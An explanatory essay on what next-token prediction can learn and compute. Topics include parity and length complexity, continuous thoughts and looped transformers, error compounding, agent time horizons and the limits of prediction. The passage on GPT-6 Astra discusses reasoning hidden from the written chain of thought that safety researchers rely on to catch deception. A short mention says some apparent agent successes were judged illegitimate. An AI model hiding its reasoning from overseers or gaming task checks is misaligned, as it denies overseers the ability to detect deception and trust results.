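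The cost of using such a simple predictor is the number of tokens it has to write. Malach calls this the length complexity. Let $h^{(t)}(x)$ be the $t$-th token that predictor $h$ writes after reading the input $x$. The length complexity of a set of functions, for a given type of predictor, is the smallest $T$ such that every function $f$ in the set has a predictor $h$ of that type with

$$h^{(T)}(x)=f(x)\quad\text{for every input }x.$$

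Parity, the question of whether the number of 1s is odd, makes a good example. Take the seven bits 1011011, and let $s$ be their sum, which is 5. A linear predictor can find the parity in three tokens:

| Token | Rule | Value when $s=5$ |
|---|---|---|
| $t_1$ | 1 if $s \ge 4$ | 1 |
| $t_2$ | 1 if $s-4t_1 \ge 2$ | 0 |
| $t_3$ | 1 if $s-4t_1-2t_2 \ge 1$ | 1 |

The three tokens are 5 in binary, and the last one is the parity. The same method needs 20 tokens for a million bits. This is consistent with Malach's proof that the number of intermediate tokens a linear predictor needs to compute the parity of $n$ bits (the length complexity) grows no faster than $\log n$.

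Learning parity is much harder if only some of the bits count and the learner doesn't know which. If the training data contains only inputs and answers, the number of steps standard gradient methods need grows exponentially with $n$. If the training sequences also include the intermediate tokens, each token follows a linear rule that is easy to learn.

A more powerful predictor can write fewer tokens, but it may be harder to train. Suppose each token can be the parity of any $k$ earlier bits. To find the parity of 64 bits, a predictor needs 63 tokens if $k$ is 2, but only 9 if $k$ is 8, because eight tokens can each cover eight bits and a ninth can combine them. However, the learner has to find the right group of bits for each token, and 64 bits contain 2,016 pairs but more than four billion groups of eight.

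Malach also tried the idea on multiplication. A simple network with 775 million parameters and no attention learned to multiply two four-digit numbers from examples that spelled out the working. It got 96.9% of the products exactly right, compared with a published figure of 5.3% for GPT-4, which had no such special training.

This is strong evidence against the claim that next-token prediction can learn only shallow patterns. But the theorem assumes training data that contain the steps, and to produce such data someone must already have a procedure for computing the function. Malach notes that collecting such data may be costly or even impossible. The requirement is hard to avoid in general. *Position* (Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2025) cites a classic result that if one-way functions exist, no efficient algorithm can learn every efficiently computable function from inputs and answers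 alone. Most text that people write leaves out many of the steps they took, so pretraining on it does not meet the theorem's condition for every task. Reinforcement learning can sometimes supply the missing steps by letting a model find ones that work.

### How much one token passes on

Each token in a model's written steps can carry at most 16.6 bits with a vocabulary of 100,000. The hidden state that produced the token might consist of 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits, nearly 4,000 times as much. Not all of those bits hold useful information, but choosing a single token clearly discards a great deal.

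Information also passes from one step to the next through attention, which lets each new position read internal states that the model stored at earlier positions. If the model worked out who "she" refers to while processing the third sentence, later positions can use that result even if no token spells it out.

The stored states cannot add depth, though. Layer 41 at a new position can read what layer 40 computed at earlier positions, but layer 1 can read only the embeddings of the tokens, so a result from the top layer can reach layer 1 in the next pass only as a token. The stored states also don't act as a private memory, because the text fully determines them. An ordinary transformer cannot pick a random number, store it without writing it, and reveal it 50 tokens later.

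Whether 16.6 bits is enough depends on how much information the next step needs. The five balls have 120 possible arrangements, which take 6.9 bits to record, so one token can hold the whole state. On a chessboard, each of the 64 squares is empty or holds one of twelve kinds of piece. Recording that directly takes about 237 bits, or at least 15 tokens. A model can spread a large intermediate result over many tokens and then read them all at once through attention. The limit on each token makes some computations slower and require more compute, but it does not make them impossible.

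### Reasoning without writing it down

Researchers have tried to pass more information from one forward pass to the next by leaving out the token. The best-known method, Coconut (2024), uses the hidden state at the end of one pass as the input embedding for the next. According to *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* (2026), training starts with written chains of thought and gradually replaces their steps with these hidden states, called "continuous thoughts".

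Each continuous thought adds a full pass through the model's layers, just as a token does, but carries much more information. *Compressed Chain of Thought* (2024) estimates that a task needing $D$ layers of computation in sequence takes roughly $D/L$ continuous thoughts in a model with $L$ layers. With 50 layers, a task of depth 1,000 would take about 20 continuous thoughts. A continuous thought can also hold several options at once, whereas a token commits the text to one. *The Latent Space* (2026), a survey, describes how Coconut can represent several lines of reasoning and explore them in parallel.

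The main drawback of continuous thoughts is in training. With ordinary text, the training program knows every token in advance and can process all positions together. It has to compute continuous thoughts one after another, because each one requires the previous pass to finish. This is the tradeoff Merrill and Sabharwal described, and it gives up some of the speed that made very large models practical. Existing text also contains no continuous thoughts for a model to imitate.

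A second approach, called recurrent depth or looping, runs the same block of layers several times before each token. This adds serial steps without adding parameters, and the model still outputs probabilities for the next token. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites proofs that a looped transformer can match any deterministic chain of thought with the same number of iterations, and can do strictly more when that number grows only logarithmically with the input length. In the cups example, a chain of thought that records every arrangement needs 1,000 entries for 1,000 moves, while a looped block could combine the moves in pairs and finish in about ten rounds. The number of rounds still has to grow with the input, because a fixed number of loops or continuous thoughts only gives the model a larger fixed depth, as He and colleagues point out.

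Results so far are mixed. Extra loops improve scores on some reasoning benchmarks, according to the overview in *BDH-CQ* (2026), and small networks that repeatedly revise an answer have done well on Sudoku, mazes and the ARC puzzles, which test abstract pattern-finding. But *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes unreliable gains from extra loops, especially in a family of models called Ouro, and other work has found that too many loops can make predictions worse. A design from September 2026, introduced in Zhang's *Recurrent Looped Transformer*, carries the decoder's final hidden state forward at every token of the prompt and the response. Zhang writes that any gains in reasoning "remain to be established".

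No leading model is publicly known to use either approach, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra may. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI had improved Astra with a technique that reveals less of the model's thinking. An anonymous source said the technique was recurrent depth, according to Hashim (2026) in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* The report alarmed safety researchers, who read models' written reasoning to catch deception and other bad behaviour. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", and did not deny that the model used recurrence. A week later, after Astra's release, Raschka (2026) still treated the architecture as a rumour in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*.

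Raschka reports that Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzles, compared with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Without a published comparison of the same model with and without loops, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the gain, if any, came from recurrence. If Pachocki's figure is right, Astra can do at most about twice as many sequential steps per token as GPT-4, so it would still have to write out most long calculations.

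## Whether errors must pile up over a long output

Writing out a long calculation gives a model more steps to work with, but each step is also a chance to make a mistake. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and at the time Meta's chief AI scientist, based a well-known argument on this. In a lecture, LeCun (2024) declared that autoregressive language models "are doomed" and drew all possible token sequences as a tree, with the correct answers as a smaller tree inside it. Suppose that each token has a probability $e$ of taking the text out of the smaller tree, and that the text can never get back in. The probability that an answer of $n$ tokens is correct is then

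$$P(\text{correct})=(1-e)^n$$

With an error rate of 1% and a text of 200 tokens, this is $0.99^{200}$, or about 13%. Longer texts do much worse:

| Error rate per token | 200 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 0.1% | 82% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 98% | 90% | 37% |

LeCun concluded that only "a major redesign" would fix this. He repeated the claim at New York University in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, and proposed his own architecture, JEPA, as the replacement.

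A related argument is that one mistake makes further mistakes more likely. Teacher forcing shows a model only true earlier tokens during training, but in use the model also has to continue from its own mistakes. A text with a mistake in it may look unlike anything in the training data, so the next token is more likely to be wrong too, and the text drifts further away. If so, the error rate would rise as the text gets longer, and the table would understate how bad a long text gets.

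The same formula can also support optimism. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses it to calculate how many steps a model can complete with a given chance of success. A model that gets 99% of steps right has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps, while one that gets 99.9% right has the same chance of completing about 693. An improvement of less than one percentage point, which would barely show on a test of single steps, therefore lets a model complete tasks about ten times as long.

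The algebra is correct, so whether the argument holds depends on its assumptions. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists three: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent of each other, and no error is ever repaired. The conclusion also depends on what counts as an error.

### Which tokens are errors, and where they fall

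The rate at which a model fails to predict the next token is far higher than $e$, because a token can differ from the original text and still be acceptable. In the earlier example, the model gave "mat" a probability of 0.64, so 36% of the time it would continue the sentence differently from the original. But "The cat sat on the sofa" is also a good sentence. The formula allows for this, because LeCun's smaller tree can contain any number of correct answers. So $e$ is high only where few continuations are acceptable, as with the digits of a product.

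The error rate therefore varies a great deal within a text. Suppose an answer depends on ten difficult choices, each with a 5% chance of error, and every other token has a 0.01% chance. The whole text is right 59% of the time if it has 200 tokens and 49% of the time if it has 2,000. If we fitted a constant error rate to the short text, we would predict 0.5% for the long one. The chance that a long text is right depends mainly on how the number of difficult choices grows with length, and in many texts it grows slowly.

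The share of texts without errors also depends on whether errors are independent. If 100 texts of 200 tokens each contain 200 wrong tokens in total, the error rate is 1%. About 13 of the texts have no errors if the errors fall at random, but 90 have none if the errors all fall in the other ten. According to *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025), LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. Fridman asked in reply whether the process might correct itself.

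### Correcting a mistake without erasing it

An autoregressive model can't delete a wrong token, but it can correct the mistake later. Suppose a model writes "17 × 24 = 398". It then checks the result by adding 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, gets 408, writes that the first figure was wrong, and gives 408 as its answer. Every later forward pass can still read the wrong number, but it can also read the check, and the final answer is right.

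The formula gives the probability that no token is wrong, but a user usually wants to know whether the final answer is right. In LeCun's tree, "398" did not take the text out of the set of correct answers, because the text could still end correctly. In a chain of thought, almost the only token the model can't recover from is one that commits it to a wrong final answer.

Miranda describes a simple model of this with two states, on track and off track. At each step, a text that is on track goes off with probability $e$, and one that is off track recovers with probability $r$. In a long text, the probability of being on track settles at

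$$\frac{r}{r+e}$$

If a model has a 1% chance of making an error at each token and a 10% chance of recovering at each token after an error, the probability that its output is on track is about 91%, practically the same after 200 tokens as after 20,000. Without recovery, that probability would be 13% after 200 tokens and keep falling.

The outcome then depends on whether the model detects its mistakes. An external checker helps. For example, a proof-checking program can reject an invalid step, and the model can try another. Miranda argues that the important contrast is between generation with such a checker and generation without one. The post proposes testing which of the two formulas better fits success rates at different lengths, but reports no results. Even when the model detects a mistake, later tokens cannot always repair it, as when an agent has emailed the wrong person or deleted the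 only copy of a file.

### What happens in long, simple tasks

Sinha and colleagues designed a task in which length is almost the only difficulty. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model gets one or more of the words, looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total. The task doesn't require outside knowledge or planning.

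The first experiment gave Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, one word per turn and let them write only the answer. All but the two smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, reaching that point would have taken 69 turns. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, so the assumption of a constant rate was wrong, but the decline does not support LeCun's critics.

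To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the model's previous answers was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When the record was entirely correct, the smaller models were still less accurate than at the start, so length alone does some harm. Very large models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect. But all these models, including the largest, made more mistakes when the record contained more wrong answers. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They attribute it to pretraining, which rewards likely continuations, because the likely continuation of a record full of mistakes is another mistake.

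This is good evidence for the drift argument, because self-conditioning makes recovery from an error less likely. It doesn't strengthen the formula itself. The formula covers the output only up to the first error, and self-conditioning begins after that.

Qwen3 models that write out their reasoning before each answer did not have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. One possible reason is reinforcement learning, which rewards success at the task instead of a likely continuation. The other is that the system removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so it has less influence on each new turn. The experiment can't separate these two effects, and removing the earlier turns helped ordinary models as well. Telling a model to check its answers did not fully solve the problem.

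People who make the drift argument sometimes add that fixing the problem would require an impossibly large collection of model mistakes with human-written corrections. Reinforcement learning avoids this because the model makes its own mistakes during training and is rewarded when it recovers from them. Sinha and colleagues trace this idea back to 2015. Another objection, raised in the LessWrong discussion *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, is that leaving the training distribution does not by itself make text false or incoherent.

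The last experiment measured how many words a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not get past six. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version of V3, managed more than 100, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If longer output simply meant more errors, the hundreds of extra tokens of reasoning should have made these results worse. For GPT-5, an 80% success rate over 2,176 steps means about one uncorrected error in 10,000 steps, whereas a rate of one in 100 would have limited it to 22 steps.

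These were the leading models of 2025, and adding numbers is far simpler than most work. Sinha and colleagues present their results as observations about those models, not as properties of transformers. Their measure for tasks with many turns also counts a run as failed after any mistake, even if the model later corrects it.

The error rate can also depend on how long the whole task is, even before the extra steps begin. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave two open reasoning models the same task at two lengths and compared their accuracy on the first steps, which both versions shared. In all four experiments, accuracy on these steps was lower in the longer version. The longer version also had longer lists in its prompt, and these accounted for the largest part of the effect, though only about half of it in the second model. An $e$ measured on short tasks can therefore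 be too low for long ones.

### A million steps without an error

A system can also stop errors from entering the text. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) did this with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. At an error rate of 1% per move, the formula gives a chance of about $10^{-4577}$ of making every move correctly.

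The system, called MAKER, splits the work so that each call to the language model handles one move. It asks for the same move several times and accepts an answer once it is three votes ahead of any other. If each vote is right with probability $p$, and all the wrong votes agree on the same wrong move, the probability of accepting the wrong one with a required lead of $k$ votes is

$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^k}$$

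When 99% of votes are right, a lead of three cuts the error rate to about one in a million moves, which gives a 34% chance of completing the puzzle. A lead of four cuts it to about one in 96 million and raises the chance to 99%. The computation required grows slowly, because most moves need only a few votes. MAKER completed all the moves without an error.

The calculation assumes that errors in different votes are independent. A few moves in the experiment needed many more votes than the rest, which suggests that the model tended to repeat the same mistake on them. MAKER reduces this problem by discarding answers that show signs of confusion. The puzzle also suits the method unusually well, since it divides into short steps and each call requires only the current position of the disks. Voting on the next step of an essay or a research project is much harder. Sinha and colleagues found that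 majority voting brought only small gains even for the running totals.

### How long a task agents can finish

Agents do work that is closer to a real job, and they can run programs, read error messages and try again. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures agents. METR pays skilled people to do tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives the tasks to an agent and fits a curve of the agent's success rate against the human time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures how hard a task the agent can do, not how long the agent runs.

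The philosopher Toby Ord applied a version of LeCun's formula to these results in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He assumed that an agent has the same risk of failure for each minute the task would take a human. Success rates then fall exponentially with task length, as in radioactive decay, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life. This predicts that the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, since $\ln 0.8/\ln 0.5\approx 0.32$.

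Later figures fit less well. For early 2026, METR put the 50% horizon of the best public models at about 12 hours and the 80% horizon at about 1.5 hours, a ratio of one eighth, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Both estimates are uncertain enough that this comparison alone doesn't rule out a ratio of one third. However, Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks were barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks, whereas a constant risk per minute would make them much harder.

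Zhao recounts that by 2026 Ord had given up the assumption of a constant hazard and concluded that an agent's risk of failure falls as a task goes on. Zhao shows that METR's curve can't establish this either, because a mix of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern. Suppose half the tasks at every length have a half-life of one hour and the other half have one of ten hours. The average success rate is then 72% for one-hour tasks, 56% for two-hour tasks, 41% for four-hour tasks and 29% for eight-hour tasks. The risk per hour seems to fall only because nearly all the longer tasks that the agent completes are of the easier kind. Zhao proves that for curves of METR's type, such a mix can always explain the pattern if the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, and a ratio of one eighth is well within that limit.

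Repeated attempts at the same task are more informative. METR gives an agent six attempts at each task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, all six would have the same result only about 3% of the time. Success therefore depends mostly on the task, and less on accidental slips during an attempt.

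*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's figures in November 2026. The best models, including GPT-6 Astra, now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*). If an agent writes 100,000 tokens during such a task and succeeds half the time, it makes about seven uncorrected fatal errors per million tokens.

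The exact horizons are uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because few tasks in the suite were hard enough. In the newest suite, most of the human times are estimates. Metavert also reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate. The trend is more certain than the horizons. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about the human times, the doubling time changed by less than 10%.

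These tasks also have a clear goal and a result that a program can check, which makes it easiest for an agent to notice a mistake. Work inside AI companies is messier. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used the companies' own data to compare 80% horizons for real work with estimates extrapolated from METR's chart. It found the estimates 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. Faisal gives Naam's figures for the real horizons as about 16 minutes and 9 minutes. The gap fits the idea that repair depends on good feedback, but it could equally come from missing context or lack of skill.

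### Slips and missing knowledge

LeCun's formula does show that a process with a steady chance of an error that nothing later catches will almost certainly fail once it is long enough. This applies to any sequence of irreversible steps, including actions chosen by a system that doesn't use tokens. To write longer texts or finish longer tasks, a model has to make fewer fatal errors or catch more of them. The measurements show models doing this over lengths that a 1% error rate would have put out of reach, but they don't show that this will continue at every length.

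The formula has much less to do with what a model knows, because the error rate depends partly on the rule that picks the tokens. Suppose a network gives the right digit a probability of 0.99 at each of 200 positions. Sampling gets all 200 digits right about 13% of the time, while greedy decoding gets them right every time. The network's parameters, and therefore what it has learned, are the same in both cases.

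When GPT-5 failed a task on all six attempts, it probably lacked some skill or piece of knowledge, and more careful generation may not help. A model can also go wrong at the first token, before errors can accumulate. This happens on Bachmann and Nagarajan's path-finding task, where training never produces an accurate predictor.

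## What the prediction task rewards, and where it stops

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting a text can take more intelligence than writing it. He was replying to a common argument that language models, such as OpenAI's GPTs, can't become more capable than the people whose text they are trained on, however well they predict it, because they only learn to imitate those people.

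### Text that is harder to predict than to write

One of Yudkowsky's examples is a web page that lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors. The results section of a scientific paper is a more ordinary example. The researchers ran an experiment and wrote down what happened, but a model that has read only the introduction and methods has to predict the results, which perhaps no person could have done in advance.

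Human error is another example. People make slips without trying, but an observer has to know a person well to predict a particular slip. Yudkowsky compares the observer to an actress who guesses which mistakes a character would make and acts them out. She can guess correctly without being as prone to mistakes as the character. People may also spend hours or days on a text, whereas the model has one forward pass for each token, as if it were improvising.

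AGI Friday gives an example it credits to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Doctors who don't understand a new disease can still write case histories, noting that a bat farmer came in with a cough and later ran a fever. A model can guess "fever" because coughs and fevers often appear together in text. But to predict many such histories accurately, it would need something like a theory of the disease, which the doctors don't have.

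The loss formula shows how training rewards such a theory. Suppose a paper describes a drug trial, the next sentence begins "The drug was", and the true next word is "effective". A reader with no idea whether the drug works might give that word a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69. If the best specialist in the field gives it 0.7, the loss is 0.36. A model with a better theory of the disease might give it 0.95, for a loss of 0.05. The formula sets no limit at the specialist's score, so a model that has reached it can still lower its loss.

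A standard identity shows how far the loss can fall. Let $p$ be the true distribution of the next token given the text so far, and $q$ the model's. The expected error is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[-\log q(x)] = H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$$

The first term, the entropy of $p$, is the uncertainty that no predictor can remove, such as uncertainty about the result of a fair coin toss. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution and the model's. When a text gives a large product of two primes and then its factors, the first term is practically zero for the factors, because the product determines them, so nearly all of a model's error in predicting them is in the second term. In these terms, Yudkowsky's conclusion is that the loss keeps rewarding better predictions beyond the level of any human predictor. This doesn't establish whether a particular network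 can learn to make those predictions.

### Text as a shadow of its causes

Yudkowsky credits Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist, with a short version of the idea, that learning to predict text means learning to predict the processes of which the text is a shadow. Sutskever used similar words in a conversation with NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4. NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023) quotes him as saying that the network learns "some representation of the process that produced the text". In a longer transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he grants that the network may seem to learn only statistical correlations, but argues that compressing them really well requires such a representation. Better prediction allows better compression because a program can store a token in about $-\log_2 p$ bits if the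 model gave it probability $p$.

In the same month, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutskever whether next-token prediction could ever surpass human performance. Sutskever answered, in Patel's *Ilya Sutskever*, that one could ask a good enough model what a person with great insight, wisdom and capability would do, even if no such person exists. The model would have learned from ordinary people how thoughts, feelings and ideas lead to behaviour, and it could extrapolate from there. Sutskever expected this to work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

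A low loss on existing text does not guarantee that kind of extrapolation. Two models could predict ordinary people equally well but disagree about an imaginary genius, and no training text would show which was right. Sutskever also told Patel in 2023 that the approach would go "really, really far". By November 2025, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he was predicting that another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but not transform what models can do.

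The online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* applies the idea to a single conversation. In *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, a physics student interviews a professor, who thinks in silence and then answers. To predict the answer accurately, a model has to predict the professor's thoughts, which depend on how the professor understands the question, what they know about physics, and how they apply it. The supplement concludes that a model that can predict a new answer must be able to reason about physics at least as well as the professor.

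This is convincing for a model that gives the whole answer a high probability before the professor begins. But in pretraining, the model predicts each token after seeing the professor's own words up to that point, a method called teacher forcing. Once the text reads "By symmetry, the field at the centre must be", the professor has already done the hard part, and a weaker physicist could supply "zero". A model can therefore predict most of the answer's tokens well without being able to produce the answer. Only the few tokens where the professor introduces a new idea really test the model's physics.

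A model that could reproduce the professor's reasoning would be as good at physics as the professor, but not necessarily better. The doctors, however, wrote down something they could not have predicted themselves, so a model that predicts their notes well has to capture more about the disease than they know.

### What a limited network can reach

The longest criticism in the replies to *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* accepted the conclusion but not the reasoning. Yudkowsky had written that predicting internet text is harder than "being an actual human", a comparison the commenter called a type error. The commenter argued that brains, among other things, predict their sensory input, and that with unlimited resources this task is about as hard as predicting the internet. Physicists who looked for the Higgs boson, for example, had to predict the readings of a detector full of colliding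 particles.

Comparing the difficulty of the two tasks therefore requires specifying a level of performance for each. At realistic levels, neither is clearly harder, since people would fail to match GPT-4 at its task, and GPT-4 would fail to match people at theirs. The commenter added that a phone can store a random 50,000-digit number that a person can't remember, but this is very little evidence of which is more intelligent.

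The commenter also objected that we can infer little from the lowest possible loss about what a limited system will learn. A perfect predictor of lottery numbers would win, but we learn nothing from this about the people who try to predict them. Yudkowsky had imagined a person making up nonsense words and a mind able to give the next one, "mongo", a probability of 20%. The commenter replied that a mind with limited resources would use almost none of them to predict such a string. Random slips are just as unpredictable. The simplest way to predict systematic errors is often to reproduce the process that causes them, which need not take more than human ability.

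Yudkowsky answered that he was rebutting one particular argument, that a system trained to imitate human text can't become smarter than the text. He agreed that the tasks people evolved to solve aren't easier in principle, and said he hadn't meant that they were. In the later discussion of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, another reader defended him by pointing out that his examples concern the slope of the loss for a model at about human level, where better inference still lowers the loss, so the minimum doesn't matter for that purpose. In another reply, a reader noted that almost every task can be done better than humans do it, including chess and calculating digits of pi.

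Rewarding superhuman skill doesn't help if the network can't acquire it. If a mathematician took a week to find the next line of a proof, the loss rewards a model for finding that line without any written working, which may be impossible for a network of the model's depth.

The reward can also be very small. In the drug trial, raising the probability from the specialist's 0.7 to 0.95 lowered the loss by 0.31 on one token. If one token in a million depends on a theory of that disease, the average loss falls by 0.0000003. A network with limited capacity gains far more from small improvements on common kinds of text. As those run out, rare and difficult predictions make up a larger share of what is left to learn, but no theorem guarantees that a network of practical size will learn them.

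### People and models in the same guessing game

Models overtook people at next-token prediction years ago. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 people guess each next token in random web texts, showing them the correct token after each guess. Over 18,530 guesses, the participants were right 29% of the time on average. GPT-3 (2020) scored 56% on the same dataset, and a model with 125 million parameters beat every participant.

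Practice made little difference. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and scored between 26% and 32%. Unfamiliar tokens may explain part of the gap, since it shrank considerably when the researchers counted only whole-word tokens.

The game records only a player's top guess, while the loss depends on the probability given to the true token. Nobody can write down 50,000 probabilities, so a second experiment with 54 people obtained them indirectly. Players saw two candidate tokens and said how likely it was that the first, rather than the second, came next. These answers are enough in principle, because a player's probability $h(y)$ for the true token $y$ satisfies

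$$h(y)=\left(\sum_{x}\frac{h(x)}{h(y)}\right)^{-1}$$

For "mat" in the earlier example, the ratios for the four tokens are 1, 0.375, 0.14 and 0.05. They add up to about 1.56, and 1 divided by 1.56 is 0.64. Shlegeris and colleagues estimated the sum from a small sample of tokens and found that people did worse than the smallest version of GPT-2. This result is less certain than the first, because people are bad at giving calibrated probabilities and the participants could choose from only eleven values between 1% and 99%.

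The models that won these games were worse than people at writing coherent text, answering questions and programming. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, whereas a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones. Prediction also rewards very broad knowledge and the use of clues to the next token that don't affect whether a text makes sense. The experiment supports Yudkowsky's view of the task, since larger models kept improving on small ones that had already beaten all the human players. It also supports the commenter, because superhuman token prediction was a poor guide to the models' other abilities.

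### What a perfect predictor would write

If training reached the lowest possible loss, the model's probabilities would match the distribution of existing text, so sampling from it would produce more text of the same kind. Critics of the no-ceiling argument point out that this text contains no superhuman answers.

When people write something like "The cure for Alzheimer's disease is", they usually go on to say that nobody has found one. A perfect predictor given that prompt should do the same. Even if the network had worked out a cure, continuing with it would be a bad prediction, because everything else in the training text suggests that the cure is unknown.

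A cleverer prompt may not help. A user could write that the year is 2050 and that a chapter from a medical textbook follows. But an existing text that begins this way is probably fiction, the work of a crank or an experiment with prompts, and a good predictor would continue the prompt accordingly. Instruction tuning changes the distribution by adding many examples of questions followed by answers. But the people who wrote those answers didn't know the cure either, so the most likely reply is still that there is none.

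Further training might even remove an ability. Children learning English often say "goed" before they learn that the past tense is "went". A partly trained model might likewise apply a rule more consistently than the people it learned from, then lose that advantage as it learned their exceptions and mistakes. Predicting text well usually goes with getting things right, but where most writers are wrong, the model with the lowest loss predicts their error.

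Existing text may also not show what causes what. Suppose health records show that 10% of people who take a vitamin catch a cold in a given month, compared with 20% of those who don't. The vitamin may prevent colds, or careful people may both take vitamins and wash their hands more often. Both theories predict the same records and give the same loss, so a model couldn't learn which is right from more records of this kind. A researcher could find out by giving the vitamin to people chosen at random, but a model in pretraining can't run experiments.

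However, the model can learn from experiments that other people ran. If the training text includes a trial of the vitamin, the two theories predict different results sections, and the right one gives a lower loss. The objection is therefore strongest for questions that nobody has tested, which are also where a superhuman answer would be most valuable.

What a model learns from prediction depends on the text as well as the objective. Training on random digits would produce nothing useful, but training on a large enough record of superhuman work could produce a superhuman model. Developers don't start with such a record, though they can use reinforcement learning to generate some of it wherever a person or a program can judge the results.

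### What a model can compute and what it tends to write

The two sides are partly talking about different things. Yudkowsky's examples concern what a network must be able to compute to predict well, while the Alzheimer's example concerns what the model will write. A network that uses a theory of the disease to predict case histories has that theory even if no prompt brings it out, just as the actress is able to avoid the mistakes her role requires.

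However, an ability that never shows in the output is of little use. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of giving the right answer to an open question. Someone who can recognize the answer would need about a million samples to find it. A prompt that raised the chance to one in a hundred would cut this to about a hundred samples, but a user who knows enough to write such a prompt may already be close to the answer. More samples don't help if nobody can recognize the right answer.

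Changing the sampling temperature alone can sometimes bring out ability that does not show under ordinary sampling, and a chess experiment measured how much.

### Beating the players a model learned from

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained three transformers with 50 million parameters each on games from the chess site Lichess. The first was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, the second up to 1300 and the third up to 1500. Each game was a string such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and the models learned to predict the next character. The training data did not include the board, the rules or the players' ratings. Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three strengths, and lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

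At a temperature of 0.001, where a model nearly always selects the most probable character, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. The first model was therefore far stronger than anyone in its training data. By the usual rating formula, a player who leads by 450 to 500 points scores more than 90% against the weaker player. The third model did not surpass its players, and none of the models did at a temperature of 1.

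The low temperature helps because it works like a vote among the players, favoring the moves they play most often. Suppose three equally strong players face the same position. Each finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise makes a blunder that the others don't.

| Move | Player A | Player B | Player C | Perfect predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best move | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Blunder 1 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
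| Blunder 2 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Blunder 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

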